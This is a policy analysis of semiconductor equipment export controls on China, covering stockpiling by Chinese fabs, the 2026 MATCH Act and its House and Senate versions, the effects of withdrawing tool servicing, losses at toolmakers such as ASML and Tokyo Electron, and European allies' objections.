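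Allen's figures for the toolmakers are another reason for caution in treating tool sales as a measure of chip output. Every year from 2016 to 2024, the three American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, also did better in China than elsewhere. Allen thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese fabs were buying ahead of the next round of controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, and Allen concluded that many machines had probably not yet been installed.

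Stockpiling is consistent with the backlog of Chinese orders that some toolmakers described to the House committee. If Allen is right, some of the tools Tokyo Electron sold in fiscal 2024 had made no chips by the end of that year, but fabs could still use them later, whatever Japan did next.

He also compared American toolmakers' sales in China with the value of American exports of chipmaking machinery to China. In 2016 the sales were 1.1 times the exports, so nearly everything the companies sold in China came from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. The companies had expanded plants in Singapore and Malaysia, and industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that covered only exports from American soil. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect tools made in California, but that KLA also had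 plants in Israel and Singapore.

American firms have therefore also profited from rules that stop at a border, as critics now accuse Tokyo Electron of doing. Allen concludes that partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and comparatively few of the benefits.

Tokyo Electron may have advantages over Lam besides looser rules. YMTC began a campaign to replace American suppliers in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to the company. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers later demanded that toolmakers remove American citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. A buyer with those aims would prefer a Japanese machine to an American one even if both countries had the same rules.

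### Whether controls strengthen Chinese toolmakers

Industry critics of the controls argue that withholding foreign machines gives Chinese toolmakers customers and state money they would not otherwise get, and that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead.

Allen answers that China wanted its own tools long before the 2022 controls. A government roadmap of September 2015 called for Chinese companies to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025, and for domestic EUV machines by 2030. State funds were also investing in Chinese toolmakers well before the controls. Allen draws a comparison with solar cells. The United States did not restrict exports of the machines that make them, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines.

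By 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value. Their share had been 1.3 percent in 2020, according to the House committee, and it has probably risen since 2023, given the Chinese competition that Nikkei Asia reported. In 2023 they supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought, though the research firm Bernstein put that figure at 15 percent. They sold almost entirely to fabs making older chips.

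In Allen's data, research spending at Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after 2022, but somewhat more slowly in the last two years. It should have grown faster after 2022 if the controls had set off a boom. Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown and says he cannot tell from the data which is right. One is that Chinese investment was already near its limit and the new controls cut off foreign parts and expertise. The other is that fabs were stockpiling so many foreign machines that they bought fewer Chinese ones for a time.

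The second explanation partly supports the industry's position, because if imports took orders away from Chinese toolmakers, ending imports would send those orders back. Allen's data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish such figures, and include the solar and battery business of Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers.

Allen supports his case with a thought experiment, which he calls extreme, in which the United States lets China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it likes. By the industry's reasoning, the sales would pay for American research and weaken China's reasons to build its own submarines, so America's lead would grow. Allen thinks it obvious that China would buy the submarines, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards, because it would never trust the supply to last.

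The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that open trade would persuade China to give up toolmaking. It is weaker against the industry's claim, which is mainly about speed. A navy is a single state buyer that can keep ordering inferior submarines until they improve, while a fab loses money when an inferior machine ruins wafers. Chinese fabs therefore had commercial reasons to prefer the best foreign tools as long as they could count on getting them. YMTC's 2019 campaign shows how a company responds when it can no longer count on that. Allen cites the campaign as proof that actual controls were not the cause, but he also says that YMTC acted out of fear of future ones.

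The comparison is even less relevant to the argument about research funding, because the five toolmakers depend on China for a large part of their revenue and American shipyards have no Chinese revenue to lose. Allen does not estimate how much research the toolmakers' Chinese revenue pays for.

He has a better answer in what toolmakers' executives told investors and reporters. In November 2022 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if China were shut out of any growth, its fabs "would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a short interruption. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2024 that the company based its sales forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers, with no separate assumption for China. Wallace of KLA said in October 2022 that it did not matter much if customers chose not to invest in China, because they would move the investment to wherever they could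 make it. Allen cites Dassen, and the House committee cites Wennink and Wallace.

All three had reason to reassure shareholders. Wallace was talking about customers that, unlike SMIC, can choose where to build, such as a Korean company with a plant in China. Allen himself notes that many companies outside China hesitate to invest in older chips because they fear a Chinese glut, so demand for the machines that make those chips might not move out of China as easily as demand for advanced machines.

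By the time of his Senate testimony in December 2025, Allen considered the controls on advanced chipmaking tools the most important that the United States had established. His main evidence was from lithography, where SMIC had reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, never received it, and had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. With such machines, he said, Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the world's best. This supports controls that the Dutch government enforces in full and that no competitor can undermine. Allen did not discuss Tokyo Electron, whose machines have substitutes. When a restricted fab replaces Lam's tools with Tokyo Electron's, demand moves to a competitor and Lam has less money for research. The executives had predicted that demand would move to another country.

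## What forced alignment would do, and who opposes it

If Japan copied the American rules, Tokyo Electron could no longer replace Lam at a restricted fab. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that the three governments align their controls and ban sales of 300-millimetre wafer tools to all of China. If the allies refused, it wanted Washington to use the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The committee forecast that China's advanced chip production would then stop.

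The committee preferred country-wide bans to bans on particular Chinese chipmakers, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. Sales records suggest a reason, since much of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue came from companies that Washington listed only later, and a country-wide ban would have stopped many of those sales. It would also have stopped sales to fabs that have nothing to do with AI, and the committee's members would bear none of the toolmakers' losses.

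### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Baumgartner, 2026) lists Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, among the original cosponsors. The Senate version comes from Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. Ricketts made a partly commercial case for it, saying that Beijing easily bypassed company-by-company restrictions with front companies and that the weaker allied rules put "American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

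The act is narrower than the committee's proposal. It would ban some tools throughout China, and nearly all tools at certain Chinese facilities.

The country-wide ban applies to tools that China cannot make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) lists several, including all immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching machines (which work at very low temperatures), and the machines that etch and fill the vertical connections through stacked chips. High-bandwidth memory depends on those connections, so this part of the bill would directly affect AI chips. Foreign-owned fabs that already operate in China are exempt.

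The facility ban covers Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, Chinese toolmakers, and the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, identifies the three chipmakers from the bill's reference to an earlier law. The ban extends to any item that contains a chip made with American technology, so it would cover an ordinary etching machine from Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron would lose the 14-nanometre customer that Lam has already lost. Both companies could probably still sell ordinary etching machines to an independent 28-nanometre fab.

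The allies would have a fixed period to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. If Japan missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend the American controls to Japanese tools and require American licences for servicing.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) stays close to the original House bill. In April, Baumgartner offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a milder replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June, he proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

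| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House texts of late April and June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong (another chipmaker) covered by name | Yes | Yes | No |
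| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance, which is roughly true of the texts as introduced but not of later House versions. It also predicts that the act would make American controls almost impossible to change, although every House version would expire after five years.

The later House texts are ambiguous about servicing. They drop the instruction to deny licences but still require officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that American and allied officials must use the same test.

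For the country-wide ban, the Senate bill sets a high bar for counting a tool as one that China can make for itself. Companies from China and the few other countries the bill treats as adversaries would have to be able to meet 75 percent of those countries' demand. Chipmakers elsewhere would also have to be just as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. Chinese toolmakers had only a small share of their home market in 2023, so few tools are likely to pass. The standard in the House texts is only "high volume", which leaves officials more room to decide that a Chinese etching machine is good enough and that Tokyo Electron may keep selling its equivalent to unrestricted fabs.

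The later House texts also protect American toolmakers. Officials may not grant an extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, and the act does not direct them to impose controls that the allies do not match. Lofgren and Padilla had complained about such one-sided controls in 2024.

### Whether Japan could comply in time

After agreeing with Washington to restrict exports in 2023, Japan took about six months and the Netherlands more than seven to put controls into effect, even though both were only adding machines to a list. The original deadline of 150 days is shorter than either government took. The 240 days in the later House texts would probably be enough for another list.

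Restricting servicing would be harder for Japan, which would have to pass new legislation or accept the American argument linking advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction. But under the act, any controls with "the same practical effect" would suffice, so Japan would not have to name China in its rules or create its own version of the Entity List.

The June text may make agreement easier. It requires American officials to consult allies about which tools and facilities to list, and lets the officials send several of their findings to Congress confidentially. Japan and the Netherlands have accepted quiet arrangements before, including an unpublished deal in 2023.

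### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April. By mid-July lawmakers were moving to add it and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. By October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

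On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supported adding a group of chip bills to the final defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the MATCH Act is one of three bills in the group and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. The other two would restrict sales of AI chips and require companies to track chips after export. Congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill when Faisal wrote on 4 December, so neither chamber had voted on it.

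Faisal describes a compromise that gives allies 150 days and requires companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools. None of the four earlier texts combines that deadline with this milder servicing rule. Negotiators may have taken one from the Senate and the other from the House, or Faisal may have repeated the deadline from the original bill.

### Whether advanced fabs would stop without servicing

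ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese fabs full time to service their tools. ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts expect all of these tools to be inoperable within a year if the companies leave. The author, who talked to people in government and the chip industry, thinks the bill would do real damage but would not stop the fabs suddenly, and supports it for anyone who thinks America's lead over China is critical to national security.

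Much depends on how officials treat licence applications. If the final bill requires only an American licence, servicing could continue wherever the Commerce Department grants one, as it often did for sales to SMIC. ChinaTalk notes that the department has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024, and expects the administration to enforce the act only as far as it must.

Even a complete ban would not remove the local engineers who service the tools. According to ChinaTalk, Tokyo Electron and ASML recruit their field engineers in China, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which would be Chinese companies. If the two firms withdrew, the fabs could hire the same engineers at higher pay. The specialists ASML flies in for some repairs would be harder to replace. The engineers would also lose access to software updates and to colleagues at headquarters, because the bill's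 definition of servicing includes remote help and training.

The loss of normal American servicing in 2022 was a partial test of forced alignment. It did not shut SMIC's advanced lines, which now make the processors for Huawei's newest Ascend chips. But Chinese fabs could still turn to Tokyo Electron for a replacement machine or help with the process, and forced alignment would remove that option too.

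Spare parts are a bigger problem than labour. An immersion lithography machine uses a laser that wears out, and ASML's engineers install replacements from its subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether those two companies could still deliver. The later House texts are clearer. They list deep ultraviolet light sources and lasers among the components that officials must consider for country-wide control. They also ban shipments to covered facilities of any item subject to American rules, which would include a laser with a chip in its controls. It remains uncertain whether Washington would enforce the ban against a Japanese supplier.

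Chinese fabs would look for parts elsewhere. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible source of lasers and says that unauthorised vendors of tool parts, some working from leaked designs, are common in the industry. Fabs could also buy parts in advance, as they did with whole machines in 2023. The original bill would give them up to 240 days to do so, including the extension, and the later House texts up to 300. Fabs could probably also strip some of the many ASML machines already in China to keep others running.

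When a machine finally fails, the consequences depend on what it does. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the standard for advanced production, though probably slower and too few to replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines quickly. A fab that switched would make fewer chips for a time. ChinaTalk does not discuss coating and developing machines, where none of the other four toolmakers competes with Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron's withdrawal might therefore do more damage there than in etching.

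China has no comparable substitute for ASML's machines. ChinaTalk writes that if they became inoperable, advanced chipmaking in China might be finished for some years. The forecast that production would halt without servicing is therefore much more plausible for ASML's machines than for Tokyo Electron's. The one-year estimate assumes strict licensing, few smuggled parts and small stocks. A slow loss of output and yield seems more likely than a halt.

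The act could affect AI chips earlier than other chips because it would cover CXMT, Huawei's main Chinese source of scarce memory. CXMT is still struggling with low yields, and a company at that stage needs more help from its suppliers than one with a settled process.

### What the toolmakers would lose

ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* summarised in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is about three times what ASML sold to already restricted companies in fiscal 2024, so the estimate must either include many buyers not on American lists or assume that sales to listed ones have grown a great deal. ASML has told investors that China will account for about 20 percent of its revenue this year, Faisal reports.

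Based on the House committee's records, about half of Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales in fiscal 2024 went to companies that were on American lists by February 2025. If that share has not changed, and China still provides 27 percent of the company's revenue, as it did in early 2026, a complete ban on sales to those customers would cost it about 14 percent of its revenue. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the act's list of facilities differs from the committee's list of companies. Demand from the AI boom would make such a loss easier to absorb now than in 2024.

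Servicing accounts for some of this money, but probably less than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk reports that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 percent of a company's income. That looks too high for ASML, which expects all of its Chinese business, including machine sales, to provide only about 20 percent of revenue.

American toolmakers would gain if equal rules stopped restricted fabs from buying Japanese tools instead, because Tokyo Electron would no longer earn money from those fabs to spend on competing products. The American companies could not win back those customers, because the act would keep American sales to them illegal without a licence. If orders moved to fabs outside China, as toolmakers' executives have predicted, Lam and Tokyo Electron would compete for them on the same terms.

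### The allies' objections

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls as a matter of sovereignty. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reason to publicise a quarrel among American allies, but it took the account from Politico.

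After the meeting, Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said Europe's controls were effective and there was no leakage. If leakage means illegal exports, the House committee's findings do not contradict him, because the committee objects to lawful sales. Sefcovic offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing", but American lawmakers believe they have already waited years for coordination to work.

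The European objections are economic as well as legal. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, called the act disastrous for ASML "and therefore also for the Dutch economy". Zeiss, a German supplier to ASML, warned that the act would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt supply chains. Zeiss would lose business whenever ASML did, and Trumpf, another important ASML supplier, is also German.

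### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

Critics of extraterritorial rules can point to the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The Reagan administration, which had hardly consulted its allies, ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop working on the pipeline. European governments were outraged and ordered their companies to resume work, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

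ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would fare better. The United States has been negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands for years, so the act would not be a surprise. Both countries have also tacitly let Washington use the foreign direct product rule against smuggling through other countries. Western Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy security, whereas the act threatens the income of particular companies.

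Long negotiations do make a difference, but they don't resolve Sefcovic and the Dutch government's complaint, which is about who decides. Accepting American help with a ban the Netherlands has chosen also doesn't imply accepting one it has rejected. ChinaTalk also overstates the contrast with energy security, because Dutch politicians tie ASML closely to the national economy.

A better reason to expect a different result is that Washington has more direct leverage over the toolmakers. The later House texts state that officials can restrict the American components that go into foreign machines. A European government could order ASML to keep supplying SMIC, as governments did with the pipeline companies, but it could not quickly replace those components. Toolmakers would probably comply even if their governments protested. The harm to Washington would then come later, for example if Japan or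 the Netherlands became less willing to cooperate on the next set of controls.

China might also retaliate. ChinaTalk argues that it may react less harshly to Congress than to the president, because the administration could tell Beijing that it had no choice. It cites as precedent the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, through which Congress denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms while the administration was pursuing better relations. It concedes that China might not care who passed the law and might restrict rare-earth exports anyway. Beijing denounced the bill in July, while it was still in Congress, which is a small sign that it considers congressional action harmful.

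The same reasoning applies to Japan, and it works against the act's main purpose. China can punish Japan for choosing to adopt the controls before the deadline, but if Tokyo waits, the controls on Tokyo Electron become an American decision that Japan can say it opposed. A Japanese government that feared retaliation might therefore prefer to miss the deadline, even if it had no objection to the controls.
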